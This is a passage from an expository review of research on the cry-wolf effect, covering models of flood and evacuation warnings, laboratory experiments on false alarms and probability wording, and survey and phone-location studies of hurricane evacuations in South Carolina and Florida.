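In Roulston and Smith's model, people react to the forecaster's general policy, not to a run of bad luck. Sawada, Kanai and Kotani (2021), in *Socio-meteorology*, built a model of flood warnings in which trust changes after each outcome. Each simulated year has a highest river flow, and a flood occurs if it exceeds a limit representing the levee's height. A forecaster estimates the chance of a flood and issues a warning if the estimate passes a threshold. The community's preparedness is the average of its memory of past floods and its trust in the warnings, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

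Trust rises by 0.1 after a correct warning, falls by 0.1 after a false alarm or a miss, and stays the same after a year with no flood and no warning. Memory jumps after a damaging flood, then loses half its strength in about 25 years. Preparedness reduces damage only when a warning comes. A flood then does 20% of the damage it would have done without a warning if preparedness is full, and 45% if preparedness is 0.5.

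Over a simulated 1,000 years, the model produced the sequence Breznitz described. A string of false alarms between years 430 and 440 reduced trust. In year 452, the forecaster correctly warned of a severe flood, but the flood did more damage than it did in an earlier model by other researchers, in which preparedness depended only on memory.

In the older model, the forecaster should warn at almost any probability if precautions are free. In the model that includes trust, the forecaster should avoid false alarms even if precautions are free, because each one increases the damage from later floods. Sawada and colleagues call this added damage an implicit cost. It could be large compared with the direct cost of precautions. *Impact of cry wolf effects on social preparedness* (2022), the published version of their work, cites an estimate that precautions cost about 2% of the damage they avoid.

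The choice of threshold mattered most behind high levees, where floods are rare, so memories fade and the forecaster has few chances to regain trust with a correct warning. Where floods are frequent, memory and trust both stay high, and the two models give similar results. When forecasts were accurate, the threshold also depended more on how trust behaved, because an accurate forecaster can adjust to the public's mood without missing many floods. An inaccurate forecaster has only a narrow range of reasonable thresholds.

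The model assumes that false alarms reduce trust, so its results are not evidence that they do. Sawada and colleagues describe the trust rule as simple and not fully supported by data. It also penalizes false alarms much more than Bayes' rule does, because a false alarm removes as much trust as a correct warning adds, however low a probability the forecaster gave. Under this rule, a forecaster whose warnings are false more than half the time will tend to lose all trust. American tornado forecasters, with a false alarm ratio of around 70%, would have lost it long ago. The model is more useful for explaining how trust recovers, since a warner must wait longer for a chance to be right when disasters are further apart.

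### The evacuation game

The first two models assume that people react badly to false alarms. *The Cry Wolf Effect in Evacuation* (Rigos, Mohlin and Ronchi, 2019) assumes that everyone is rational, and the effect still appears. The model is a game between an authority and an evacuee. The authority has a detector, such as a smoke alarm or a camera, which is right with a known probability. It sees the detector's reading and decides whether to order an evacuation. The evacuee sees only the order and decides whether to obey. Both lose something if the evacuee leaves, and the authority loses something extra by giving the order. Both lose a great deal if the evacuee stays during a real threat.

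Suppose that one threat in ten is real and that the detector is right 80% of the time. The chance of a real threat is then 31% after an alarm and 2.7% after an all-clear. Suppose also that the authority wants people to leave if the chance is above 2%, but that residents, who would lose a day's pay by leaving, want to leave only if it is above 20%.

If the authority ordered evacuations only after an alarm, an order would mean a 31% chance of danger and everyone would obey. But the authority would then want to give orders after an all-clear too, because the 2.7% chance of danger is still above its own limit of 2%. If it always gave the order, an order would mean only a 10% chance of danger and everyone would stay. In equilibrium, the authority gives the order after every alarm and about 22% of all-clears. An order then means a 20% chance of danger, at which evacuees are indifferent between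 leaving and staying, and they obey only some of the time. If the authority treats leaving and giving the order as each doing harm equal to 1% of the loss it fears, evacuees obey about 59% of orders.

Better detection removes the problem. With a detector that is right 90% of the time, the chance of danger after an all-clear falls to 1.2%, which is below the authority's limit, so the authority no longer has a reason to order an evacuation without an alarm. Evacuees know this, so they now take an order to mean a 50% chance of danger, and all of them leave.

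A higher cost of ordering an evacuation can have the same effect. If giving the order cost 2% of the loss instead of 1%, the authority would give it only when the chance of disaster was above 3%, and would stay silent after an all-clear. An order would again imply a 31% chance of disaster, and everyone would obey. Rigos and colleagues point out that this method is wasteful, because the authority bears a higher cost without learning anything new about the threat. It works because evacuees can infer that the authority wouldn't have accepted that cost on weak evidence. Some commentators apply the same reasoning to AI companies that give up revenue to back their warnings.

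Evacuees in this game don't count past false alarms. They hold back because they know that the authority has a motive to order evacuations on weak evidence. Their situation is like that of the shepherd's neighbours, except that the neighbours now know that their ratio differs from his and allow for it. This reluctance disappears when the difference runs the other way. Rigos and colleagues suggest that an evacuation order in an airport is likely to be credible, because travellers lose little by leaving while the authority has to answer for the disruption.

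The model assumes that evacuees know how good the detector is and what the authority wants. Real evacuees often know neither, and an authority with a better detector gains nothing until people learn that it has one. Evacuees in the model also cannot see danger for themselves or watch what their neighbours do, both of which would affect a real evacuation. Rigos and colleagues favour announcing fire drills in advance, because a surprise drill is an order without a threat behind it and makes the next order less credible.

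### The warner's dilemma

Improving detection is slow and expensive, so most warners must work with the evidence they have and trade false alarms against misses. A higher threshold can also delay warnings, because the harm may begin while a forecaster waits for more evidence. Brooks and Correia found that when American tornado forecasters apparently became stricter about issuing warnings in 2012, the average notice for tornadoes with an advance warning fell from about 19 minutes to 16. The share of tornadoes already on the ground when the warning came rose to 12.4%, almost 40% above the earlier trend. The loss of advance warning was greatest for weaker tornadoes, so it probably did less harm than one would infer from the number of misses alone.

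Where misses can kill many people, the cost-loss rule favours a low threshold for acting on a warning. In *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts*, Ardid, Dempsey and colleagues (2026) applied the rule to volcanoes by running a forecasting program on old seismic records. They estimate that if officials had acted on the program's alarms at Mount Ontake in Japan, losses from the 2014 eruption, which killed 63 people, would have been about 90% lower, even though the program would have produced 40 false alarms in 2013 and 2014. A false alarm at Ontake means closing the summit and some hiking trails for a while, which is a small harm compared with dozens of deaths.

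For Whakaari, a New Zealand volcano whose 2019 eruption killed 22 people, researchers assumed that each false alarm cost $0.5 million and that one missed eruption in five caused a catastrophic loss of $20 million. The average loss per miss is therefore $4 million, which gives a cost-loss ratio of one eighth, so seven false alarms for each correct warning would break even. Although a miss cost eight times as much as a false alarm on average, the best threshold for the warning program was still fairly high, between 0.85 and 0.90 on its scale, because at low settings false alarms became so common that their cost outweighed the benefit of warning.

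The Ontake estimate assumes that people respond to the forty-first alarm as they did to the first. For the listener in the earlier example, 40 false alarms in a row would reduce belief in the source to 1.5%, and she would have stopped acting on its warnings long before then. Officials can close a trail whether or not hikers believe the forecast, so the assumption is more reasonable for trail closures than for a town whose residents must choose to leave. Ardid and colleagues recommend lower thresholds only if the authorities can keep the public's trust and compliance despite the extra alerts.

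When a miss is much worse than a false alarm, a public that judges warners by their number of mistakes will push them to warn too rarely. A forecaster who wants to make as few errors as possible, whichever kind they are, should warn only when harm is more likely than not. With a cost-loss ratio of 0.1, the right threshold is a 10% chance of harm, so this forecaster's threshold is five times too high. People may well judge warnings this way. In *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*, Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee (2026) tested how people value warning signals, and the results best fitted a rule of thumb that ignores the difference between misses and false alarms.

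The warner also has a reputation to protect. *Warning Against Recurring Risks* presents a model, inspired by the World Health Organization's pandemic alerts, in which an agency has private information about a recurring danger. The agency must weigh the response it can get today against its reputation, which affects the response to later warnings. Keeping quiet about a moderate risk could be the right decision if it preserves belief for a more serious one. But an agency that fears embarrassment could also use that reasoning as an excuse to keep quiet, and outsiders would find it hard to tell which motive had prevailed.

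Fear of embarrassment appears to be common. In *Crying wolf*, Caviola, Coleman and colleagues (2024) found across ten studies with 5,342 participants that people were reluctant to warn of unlikely but large-scale risks. They expected others to see them as alarmist and blame them for wasting society's resources if the harm didn't come. The shepherd in the earlier example warned more readily than his neighbours wanted because he had more to lose from a wolf. An official who expects blame for a false alarm, and little credit for preventing a disaster, has the opposite incentive and will stay silent about risks the public would want to hear about.

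Roulston and Smith propose that forecasters publish probabilities instead of plain warnings. To issue a plain warning, a forecaster has to guess both the public's cost-loss ratio and its tolerance for false alarms. If the forecaster announces a 5% chance instead, listeners can each decide whether to act according to their own costs and losses. This works well for private choices such as whether to bring in the washing or board up a window. But someone must still decide for everyone whether to close a mountain or evacuate a town, and that requires a single threshold.

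## Experiments on repeated false alarms and on how warnings are worded

Places with many false alarms also differ from other places in their housing, their incomes and how often real disasters strike, so a survey can't easily show whether the false alarms or these other differences affect how people respond. An experimenter can avoid this problem by deciding how many false alarms each participant gets. But the participants face only a shock, a small loss of money or a simulated traffic hazard.

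### Cancelled shocks

Breznitz based *Cry Wolf* on laboratory experiments. According to Nautilus, he threatened participants with painful shocks and then cancelled them, and he found that every false alarm made the warnings less credible. In an earlier study, *Termination of a stressful task reduces fear of an approaching shock*, Hess and Breznitz had 96 people wait six minutes for an unavoidable electric shock and measured their fear by heart rate. Half of them also did another stressful task late in the wait, and when it ended they became less afraid of the shock. Fear can therefore fall while belief in the threat stays the same, which makes heart rate an imperfect measure of credibility.

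One of the book's experiments also looked at protective behaviour. Three warnings, A, B and C, filled the three minutes before the shock, and participants could protect themselves at any point. Breznitz found that most of those who did so acted as soon as Warning A began. If people outside the laboratory behave the same way, lost credibility will reduce protective action mostly at the first warning of a series, because relatively few of those who ignore it will respond to later ones.

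A cancelled shock is an unusual false alarm because the experimenter both makes the threat and decides whether to carry it out, whereas a weather forecaster doesn't control the weather. After two cancellations, a participant might reasonably conclude that the experimenter never intends to deliver a shock.

### Salting the roads

In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) used a task closer to ordinary forecasting. Psychology students played the manager of a company that keeps a town's roads free of ice. On each of 60 simulated nights, they saw a temperature forecast based on real records from two cities in Washington State and decided whether to salt the roads. Salting cost $1,000 of play money. If they didn't salt and the temperature fell below freezing, they paid a $5,000 penalty.

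*Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) reports the experiment in full. Most participants also had a computer aid that recommended salting whenever the chance of freezing reached a threshold. The right threshold under the cost-loss rule is 20%, but the researchers gave different groups aids set at 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%. It froze on 18 of the 60 nights. The last column of the table shows how much of the $70,000 starting budget a participant would have left after following every recommendation.

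| Aid's threshold | Nights it advised salt | False alarms | False alarm ratio | Freezes missed | Final balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 | 0.68 | 0 | $14,000 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 | 0.64 | 2 | $15,000 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 | 0.60 | 6 | $10,000 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 | 0.53 | 11 | $0 |

Half of the participants with an aid saw only its advice, and the other half also saw the chance of freezing. A control group saw the temperature forecast alone. LeClerc scored compliance by comparing participants' decisions with those of the control group. A score of 1.00 means that the advice had no influence, and higher scores mean that participants followed it more closely. Participants rated their trust in the forecasts from 1 to 6. These are the averages for the 354 people in the final analysis, leaving out the control group:

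| Aid's threshold | Compliance, advice only | Compliance, advice and probability | Trust, advice only | Trust, advice and probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.05 | 1.06 | 2.29 | 2.38 |
| 20% | 1.11 | 1.20 | 2.42 | 2.83 |
| 30% | 1.10 | 1.23 | 2.69 | 2.77 |
| 40% | 0.99 | 1.00 | 2.57 | 2.94 |

Participants whose aid had a 10% threshold complied less than those whose aid had a 20% threshold. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) quotes LeClerc and Joslyn as saying that, to their knowledge, this was the first evidence from a controlled experiment of a cry-wolf effect on weather decisions. They considered the effect moderate and said false alarms may be a "subtle contributing factor" when people ignore weather warnings.

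False alarms may not be the whole explanation, because the 10% aid also gave worse advice. It recommended salting when the chance of freezing was between 10% and 20%, and on those nights salt costs more than it saves on average. Some participants may have ignored the aid for that reason, but they would have done better to follow it. Following every recommendation had an expected cost of about $963 a night, compared with $1,084 for participants who saw only the advice, who did no better than the control group.

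The 40% aid produced the fewest false alarms. With the two formats combined, participants trusted it most but complied with it least. It also missed 11 of the 18 freezes, so participants probably learned to salt on some nights when its advice was not to.

Roulston and Smith had proposed that forecasters could increase compliance by raising their threshold. LeClerc tested this by comparing the 20% and 30% aids among participants who saw only the advice, and found no significant difference in compliance, trust or decision quality. The test was weak because it compared only 73 people and the false alarm ratio differed by just four percentage points.

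Stating the probability helped more. Among participants with the 20% aid, it raised compliance from 1.11 to 1.20 and cut the expected cost of their decisions from $1,050 to $991 a night. The lowest possible expected cost was $920, so stating the probability closed nearly half the gap. Trust also rose, but the increase could be due to chance.

### False alarms compared with misses

*False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices* (Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel, 2023) varied false alarms and misses separately, which LeClerc and Joslyn could not do. In the experiment, 2,000 UK residents played an online game of ten seasons. They had 500 points in each season and would lose them all if the climate was extreme. Participants saw a forecast of the probability of an extreme season, labelled as a warning if it was 60% or higher, and stated the most points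 they would pay for full protection. At the end, the computer picked one season and a random price, and participants bought protection if their offer was at least that high. Their remaining points were worth up to £5.

For the first nine seasons, one group received accurate forecasts, a second received too many warnings and a third too few. In the tenth season everyone received an accurate forecast, though nobody knew this, and the researchers compared the offers.

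| Forecasts in seasons 1–9 | Seasons with a false alarm | Seasons with a miss | Average offer after a warning | Average offer with no warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 13% | 13% | 330 | 170 |
| Too many warnings | 48% | 14% | 305 | 170 |
| Too few warnings | 13% | 47% | 349 | 202 |

People who had received too many warnings offered 25 points (about 8%) less after a new one. Without a warning, they behaved like the group with accurate forecasts. Misses led people to offer more whether or not a warning came, although Hembach-Stunden and colleagues had expected misses to weaken the response to warnings. All these effects were small compared with the effect of the probability in the forecast.

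Participants seem to have reacted too little to false alarms by the standard of Bayes' rule. The researchers designed the game so that an extreme season followed 72% of warnings in the accurate system but only 43% in the system with too many warnings. Someone who had learned these odds and cared only about average winnings would have offered about 140 points less in the second system. Nine seasons aren't enough to learn the odds with confidence, and it was reasonable to give some weight to the forecast, but 25 points is still a small adjustment.

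The group that received too few warnings offered the most after a warning, even though it had the highest false alarm ratio, at about 81%, against 58% for the group that received too many and 25% for the group with accurate forecasts. Its members had seen only one or two warnings each, on average, while extreme seasons had repeatedly caught them unprepared. They therefore had much more evidence that the forecasts understated the danger than that the warnings were unreliable. We can't use a false alarm ratio to predict how people will respond unless we also know how many warnings they have received and how many disasters came without one.

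False alarms in the first three seasons reduced the final offer about as much as those in the last three, whereas recent misses mattered more than early ones. LeClerc found similar persistence in an earlier version of the road-salting task, where participants who began with a run of inaccurate forecasts didn't regain their trust when accuracy improved. However, these games lasted only minutes, and the effect could still fade between real hurricane seasons.

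### Alarms in machines and cars

Researchers who study machine alarms distinguish compliance, which means responding when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which means getting on with other work while it is silent. The engineering psychologists Stephen Dixon, Christopher Wickens and their colleagues found that false alarms make operators slower or less willing to respond to an alarm, while misses make them keep checking the equipment themselves. Hembach-Stunden and colleagues found much the same division in their game, except that the group with many misses also spent extra after warnings. They note that machine-alarm experiments have produced conflicting results on whether false alarms also affect what operators do when the alarm is silent.

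Operators discount an unreliable alarm in several ways. In the studies that LeClerc reviews, some respond later, some answer either every alarm or none, and some match the odds, answering about 60% of alarms if about 60% are true. Matching is usually a mistake, because if a 60% chance of a true alarm is enough to justify answering, operators who can't tell which alarms are true should answer them all.

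*False Alarm Effects in Early Warnings for Emergency Vehicles* (Weibull, Lidestam and Prytz, 2023) tested 110 drivers on a busy simulated motorway for half an hour. Most received three in-car warnings that a police car or ambulance was approaching. When a warning was false, no vehicle came. At the third warning, drivers whose earlier warnings had all been true took 14.2 seconds to move over after the emergency vehicle came into view, while drivers who had experienced any false alarm took 18.3 seconds.

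Two false alarms did not slow drivers significantly more than one. Drivers averaged 19.8 seconds after two false alarms and 17.6 seconds after one, and a gap that large would occur by chance about 7% of the time if the second false alarm made no difference. The groups were probably too small to show whether it did.

A bigger problem is that each false alarm also deprived drivers of practice at moving over. Drivers who received only true warnings took 21.8 seconds to move over for their first emergency vehicle, 17.0 for their second and 14.2 for their third. Drivers who had received two false alarms met their first emergency vehicle at the third warning and took 19.8 seconds, less than the other group took for its first. Lack of practice could explain much of the apparent false-alarm effect. Weibull and colleagues found no significant difference at the second warning between drivers whose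 first warning had been true and those whose first had been false.

In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, Song and Wolfe (2026) asked people to spot hazards in short dashcam videos. When every beep signalled a real hazard, participants responded sooner with beeps than without, by about 0.4 seconds for the earliest beeps. In a second experiment, half of the videos contained no hazard, and either 20% or 50% of the beeps were false. The beeps gave no benefit at either rate. False alarms may have taught participants to ignore the beeps, but participants also found most hazards without help, which left little room for improvement.

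Some other driving studies found little or no false-alarm effect. Song and Wolfe cite simulator experiments in which drivers complied about equally often at different false alarm rates. Those experiments had at most eight false alarms per session, while Song and Wolfe's own had at least 20. In one of the cited experiments, drivers with an unreliable system coped better when it missed a critical danger, because they had stopped depending on it. Weibull and colleagues describe a study of collision warnings on real roads. Only the highest false alarm rate, above 60%, changed how young drivers behaved, and no rate affected drivers over age 60.

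Evidence from ordinary traffic also suggests that drivers can benefit from warnings that are mostly false. Few collision warnings precede a near-collision, yet Song and Wolfe cite analyses of police records in which cars with collision-warning systems had fewer crashes. Drivers can usually check a warning by glancing at the road, so a false one takes little time or attention.

### Fading attention without false alarms

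The groups with more false alarms in the road-salting and seasonal-forecast experiments also received more warnings, so they might have responded less because they believed the warnings less or because they had seen so many. Brain imaging shows that repetition alone can dull the response. In *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects*, Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues (2020) scanned 22 people while they looked at pictures of 20 security warnings and 20 ordinary software screens. Each picture was shown six times, in random order, for three seconds each time.

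Activity in brain regions involved in vision and attention fell steadily with each repetition, while activity in regions linked to mind-wandering increased. Warnings produced a stronger response than ordinary screens in several regions, including one associated with anticipating unpleasant events. In that region, though, the response to warnings faded about as fast as the response to a spreadsheet. Participants were only looking at pictures of warnings, so none of the warnings was a false alarm. Their attention faded although they had no new reason to doubt the warnings.

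Kirwan and colleagues measured brain activity, not whether people clicked through warnings on their own computers. Earlier studies they cite, some of which tracked eye or mouse movements, found that attention to warnings fell after two or three exposures.

Dulled attention and lost belief presumably need different remedies. Changing how a warning looks might make people notice it again, but it gives sceptics no reason to believe it. A better record might restore belief, but only among people who still notice the warnings. In the seasonal-forecast game, lost belief seems the better explanation for the lower offers from participants who had received too many warnings. These participants were clearly still reading the forecasts, because their offers rose with the stated probability as steeply as those of people with accurate forecasts.

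### Stating the odds

*Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* (Bolton and Katok, 2018) compared stated probabilities with plain recommendations in a game of 100 rounds. Players risked losing 100 tokens in each round, and the chance of a loss averaged 50%. In one version, protection cost 75 tokens, so it was worth buying only when the chance of a loss was above 75%. In those rounds, players who saw the probability bought protection 88% of the time, compared with 62% for players who saw only a recommendation to buy it.

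Plain recommendations did slightly better than probabilities when the forecast supported what players would have done anyway. Players followed a recommendation to take the risk 86% of the time, compared with 81% when a probability implied the same choice. Showing both the recommendation and the probability gave most of the benefit of each.

The more forecasts had proved wrong, the less likely players were to follow one that called for a change from their usual choice. This effect was stronger when they saw only recommendations. Bolton and Katok suggest that a plain recommendation sounds certain, so when nothing happens, players take it as a sign that the forecaster was wrong, whereas a stated 80% chance already allows for that possibility. The study's count of wrong forecasts includes misses as well as false alarms, so it doesn't isolate the cry-wolf effect.

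The gain probably doesn't come only from preserved trust. A probability also gives players more information, because someone who sees only "take the cost" can't tell a 76% chance from a 99% chance. In a follow-up experiment, the researchers told players how they had calculated the recommendation, but found little evidence that this explanation could replace the probability. Similarly, in LeClerc's earlier experiment with the road-salting aid, participants followed its advice for only three nights on average before giving up on it, and explaining its long-run benefits made no difference.

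Rewording a warning in other ways may not help. *Responses to severe weather warnings and affective decision-making* reports a field experiment run during real episodes of threatening weather. Standard warnings described only the weather, such as the wind speed, while others also described its likely effects. Adding the effects didn't lead more people to change their behaviour. People responded more when the warning came closer to the event, perhaps because an imminent threat is more frightening.

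### From short games to rare disasters

Participants in these experiments saw many warnings come true. The roads froze on 18 nights out of 60, and half of the seasons in the British game were extreme, so even a poor warning system had many chances to be right. People who live below a dam may hear false alarms for decades and never hear a true one that would restore their belief in the warnings. The experiments could therefore understate how much false alarms matter for rare disasters.

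The experiments could overstate the effect in other ways. Participants knew little about the source except its record, while people facing a real storm can look at the sky, ask the neighbours or draw on years of experience with a forecaster. Participants also went through sixty nights in one sitting, which makes false alarms easy to notice and count. By contrast, Trainor and colleagues found almost no relationship between the official false alarm ratio and how common residents thought false alarms were.

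The stakes matter too. People take a small cash prize less seriously than their lives, and protection in the experiments was expensive relative to the possible loss. In the road-salting task and the 100-round game, it cost between a fifth and three quarters of that loss, so a modest fall in belief could be enough to make it not worth buying. Going down to the basement takes almost no effort compared with the harm a tornado can do, so a household could lose as much belief as a player in one of these games and still have good reason to shelter.

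The experiments that support stating probabilities also used fairly high ones. The chance of freezing ranged from 8% to 51% in the road-salting task, and the chances in the seasonal forecasts ranged from 15% to 85%. Warnings of rare disasters may have to state a chance of 1% or less, and LeClerc cites evidence that people sometimes treat a probability near zero as no risk at all. In the earlier road-salting experiments, plain advice was most useful when the chance of freezing was low but still high enough to justify salt. Someone told that a dam has a 1% chance of failing may be less likely to leave than someone simply told to go.

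## Hurricane and tsunami evacuations, and a failed earthquake prediction

Evacuating for a hurricane is a much greater burden than sheltering in a basement. A family may lose several days' pay and spend hours in traffic, only to learn that the storm went somewhere else. If false alarms make people less willing to act, the effect should be easier to find among people told to evacuate than among people who only have to walk downstairs.

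The geographers Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter looked for evidence in South Carolina that false alarms weaken later warnings. In 1996 the state's governor ordered two nearly identical evacuations of the coast, for Hurricane Bertha in July and for Hurricane Fran less than two months later. Forecasts had shown both storms approaching the state, but both came ashore in North Carolina.

### Leaving twice for storms that missed

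Dow described the study in *Crying Wolf* (1998), an online talk for emergency managers. Less than two weeks after Fran, interviewers questioned 128 residents of Hilton Head and 143 of Myrtle Beach at the entrances of large grocery and discount stores. Of these 271 people, 42% had left home for Bertha and 60% for Fran, the stronger storm. Most (76%) had made the same choice both times.

Since the share of residents evacuating rose by 18 points, the other 24% must consist of about 21% who stayed for Bertha but evacuated for Fran, and about 3% who evacuated for Bertha but stayed for Fran. Anyone put off by a wasted evacuation would be in that 3%, which is only about one in fourteen of those who evacuated for Bertha. These estimates are approximate because the interviewers accepted anyone who had been in the area for at least one of the storms, so the two evacuation rates may describe slightly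 different groups.

Earl Baker's earlier review of surveys taken after at least twelve hurricanes between 1961 and 1989 came to a similar conclusion. According to *Annotated Bibliography for Public Risk Communication on Warnings for Public Protective Actions* (Mileti, Bandy and colleagues, 2006), Baker found that the great majority of people who evacuate unnecessarily will still leave when another hurricane threatens.

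The South Carolina interviewers also asked people whether they would leave for the next storm. About a third said yes, 48% said it depended and 21% said no. Only a few of those who said no mentioned storms that had missed, though one complained that "Government leaders cried wolf too often". More of them thought that their home was safe, or safer than anywhere else. Of those who said no, 81% had stayed home for both Bertha and Fran, so they hadn't been through a wasted evacuation that year, but they could still have taken the two misses as proof that they were right to stay.

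Fran's strength makes the rise from 42% to 60% hard to interpret. Some residents may have lost faith in the orders after Bertha but left for Fran anyway because it looked more dangerous. Earlier false alarms could also have lowered evacuation rates before the study began. Three quarters of residents had already faced a hurricane threat, and both rates were well below the 90% or more that Baker reported for the most exposed coasts when officials gave strong, clear orders. Dow and Cutter had no measurement from before Bertha, so they couldn't tell whether the 42% rate was already reduced.

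A difficult evacuation can also make people reluctant to leave the next time, even if they fully believe the warning. Hilton Head has only one road off the island, and confusion during the Bertha evacuation caused a large traffic jam. Some residents decided to wait for the traffic to clear, and by then the storm was clearly heading north, so they never left.

### Six storms in three years

Two storms are too few to separate the effect of false alarms from the effect of storm strength. In *South Carolina's Response to Hurricane Floyd* (2000), Dow and Cutter followed one group of residents of Horry County, which includes Myrtle Beach, through six storms. Interviewers had asked the group in September 1998, after Hurricane Bonnie, how they had responded to Bonnie, Bertha and Fran. Dow and Cutter mailed them a second survey in the autumn of 1999, and 123 replied.

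| Storm | Date | Highest wind speed (mph) | Residents who left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bertha | July 1996 | 115 | 38% |
| Fran | August–September 1996 | 121 | 46% |
| Bonnie | August 1998 | 115 | 44% |
| Dennis | August–September 1999 | 104 | 17% |
| Floyd | September 1999 | 155 | 84% |
| Irene | October 1999 | 109 | 7% |

Several storms had barely missed these people before Floyd approached, and 84% of them still left. But Floyd's winds were far stronger than those of any other storm in the table, and residents knew it. Of the 76 evacuees who gave a main reason for leaving, 37% named the storm's severity, 24% where it was likely to land, and 16% the governor's advice or order. A very frightening storm can make most people leave even if false alarms have made them less likely to leave for an ordinary one.

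Bertha and Bonnie make a better comparison because their highest wind speeds were the same. Of the group, 38% left for Bertha and 44% left for Bonnie, after Bertha and Fran had both missed. A false-alarm effect should have lowered the second figure. But the difference is only about seven people, and the group was recalling Bertha from two years earlier and Bonnie from a few weeks earlier. The gap would disappear if a few people had forgotten leaving for Bertha.

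Irene is the only storm that might show a false-alarm effect. Only 7% of people evacuated for it, compared with 17% for Dennis, although Irene's winds were slightly stronger. Both were only tropical storms by the time they reached land. Irene came just a month after Floyd, when most of these people had evacuated for nothing. Dow and Cutter note that some drivers fleeing Floyd had needed more than 15 hours to cover 100 miles. People may have stayed home for Irene because they doubted the warnings, because they dreaded the roads or because the storm was weakening.

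The 84% is also too high to represent the county. Dow and Cutter telephoned a random sample of 536 coastal households about Floyd, and 64% had left (62% in Horry County). The people in the repeat group had volunteered for further interviews and then returned a survey, so they were probably more concerned about hurricanes than their neighbours. Of this group, 89% had evacuated at least once since 1996, while only 44% of the telephone sample had ever evacuated before Floyd. Still, the telephone sample didn't depend on volunteers, and its 64% was the highest evacuation rate reported in the state since Hurricane Hugo in 1989.

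In the telephone survey, 17% of the people who evacuated for Floyd gave past experience as their main reason for leaving, and 7% of those who stayed gave it as their main reason for staying. Hugo had badly damaged the southern part of that coast, and people there cited experience as a reason to go. In Horry County, which had mostly seen near misses, experience was the second most common reason for staying, though only 15 people answered the question and only four of them gave that reason.

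These storms were near misses, not false alarms in which nothing happened. Most came ashore within 100 miles north of Myrtle Beach, and 44% of the repeat group had suffered hurricane damage at some time. Dillon points out that near misses can make people either more or less likely to leave the next time. Residents could see on television that the forecasters had been right about the storm and wrong only about its path. They might have lost more trust in the forecasters if no storm had formed at all.

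### Whether people still believed the governor

Dow concludes in the talk that crying wolf had only a minor effect on what residents did, but also reports that government officials lost significant credibility. If both findings are right, Breznitz's account is only half right, because false alarms reduced belief in the warner but that loss of belief did not reduce protective action.

The evidence for the loss of belief comes mostly from one question in the 1996 interviews, which asked people for their most reliable source of information about the hurricanes. About 6% to 8% of the answers were the governor's office, and 15% to 18% were the Weather Channel, a cable television station. Fewer than 2% of the people who said their next evacuation "depends" said it would depend on an order from the governor or local officials.

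These numbers are low, but they don't show a decline, because nobody asked the same people before the false alarms. The question also made residents choose among sources. A resident who thought the governor honest and competent might still have named the Weather Channel because it showed the storm's position all day.

A later question avoids this problem. In 1999 Dow and Cutter asked the Horry County group whether each source underestimated hurricane risks, overestimated them or got them about right.

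| Source | Underestimated | Just right | Overestimated | No opinion or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather Channel | 5% | 57% | 27% | 11% |
| Local television | 5% | 56% | 31% | 8% |
| Governor | 9% | 39% | 27% | 26% |
| National television | 7% | 33% | 37% | 24% |

By this time officials had advised 63% of the group at least five times to evacuate. People were still no more likely to accuse the governor of exaggerating than to accuse the Weather Channel of it. The governor got fewer "just right" answers largely because a quarter of the group gave no opinion. Among those who gave one, 52% thought the governor had the risk about right, compared with 64% for the Weather Channel. This looks more like indifference to the governor as a source of weather information than the contempt Aesop's villagers felt for the boy.

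Residents who doubted the governor had another source of information. Two thirds of the group checked the Weather Channel at least every hour during a hurricane or left it on all day. They could judge a storm's strength and path themselves and leave for their own reasons. That may be why evacuation rates held up. It also means the rates don't strictly measure compliance, because many people who left were not acting on the order. A loss of belief in officials could do more harm where the public can't independently check a danger.

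People may also underrate the influence of orders on their own decisions. *Households' Evacuation Decision in Response to Hurricanes Katrina and Rita* (Huang, 2014) combined the results of hurricane studies published since 1991. People's reported reliance on the authorities for information had almost no correlation with whether they evacuated, averaging 0.02. Receiving an official warning had an average correlation of 0.36 with evacuating, which is fairly strong for studies of this kind. Officials give orders to the people in most danger, so this correlation exaggerates the effect of the order itself. The published version of the review, *Who Leaves and Who Stays?* (Huang, Lindell and Prater, 2016), also lists official warnings among the factors that matter.

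Phone location records don't depend on what people remember or admit. *Constructing Evacuation Evolution Patterns and Decisions Using Mobile Device Location Data* (2021) tracked 807,623 smartphone users in Florida during Hurricane Irma in 2017. About 58% of those in mandatory evacuation zones left home, compared with 34% in areas with a voluntary order and 33% in areas with no order. Part of the gap must come from the greater danger in the mandatory zones, but the voluntary orders seem to have had almost no effect.

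Gellman, Hennighausen and colleagues (2024), in *The Cost of Hurricane Evacuations*, found the same contrast in phone data from eight south-eastern states between 2018 and 2023. They estimated that people were willing to accept nearly twice the travel costs to get away from a hurricane under a mandatory order as under a voluntary order or none. So mandatory orders still persuade people to leave coasts where many past storms have turned away. Researchers would have to compare areas with many past false alarms and areas with few to find out whether the orders would persuade more people without that history.

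In the same research, evacuations cost between $11 million and more than $120 million per storm, which gives an idea of what a false alarm costs. On average, this was about a tenth of the value that US officials would place on the lives lost, though for a few less damaging storms with many evacuees, the evacuation cost more than that value. A true cost-loss ratio would require the number of people who would have died if everyone had stayed, which nobody can observe. Still, the figures suggest that a warning must be much more likely to come true to justify evacuating a coastal home than to justify going down to a basement.

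### Other hurricane studies

Huang's review also gives the most direct evidence on wasted evacuations outside South Carolina. Five of the studies examined whether people who had once left an area that a hurricane then missed were less likely to leave in a later storm. Four found that they were, as the false-alarm hypothesis predicts. But the average correlation was only −0.06, with a 95% confidence interval of −0.15 to 0.04, so it could be due to chance.

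A correlation of −0.06 is small. If half of a town's residents had once evacuated unnecessarily and half of the town left for the next hurricane, it would mean that 47% of those who had evacuated unnecessarily left, compared with 53% of the others. At the unfavourable end of the interval, the gap would be 15 points, which would matter a great deal to an emergency manager. Huang treats six studies as the minimum for a meaningful average, so these five can't rule out a gap that large.

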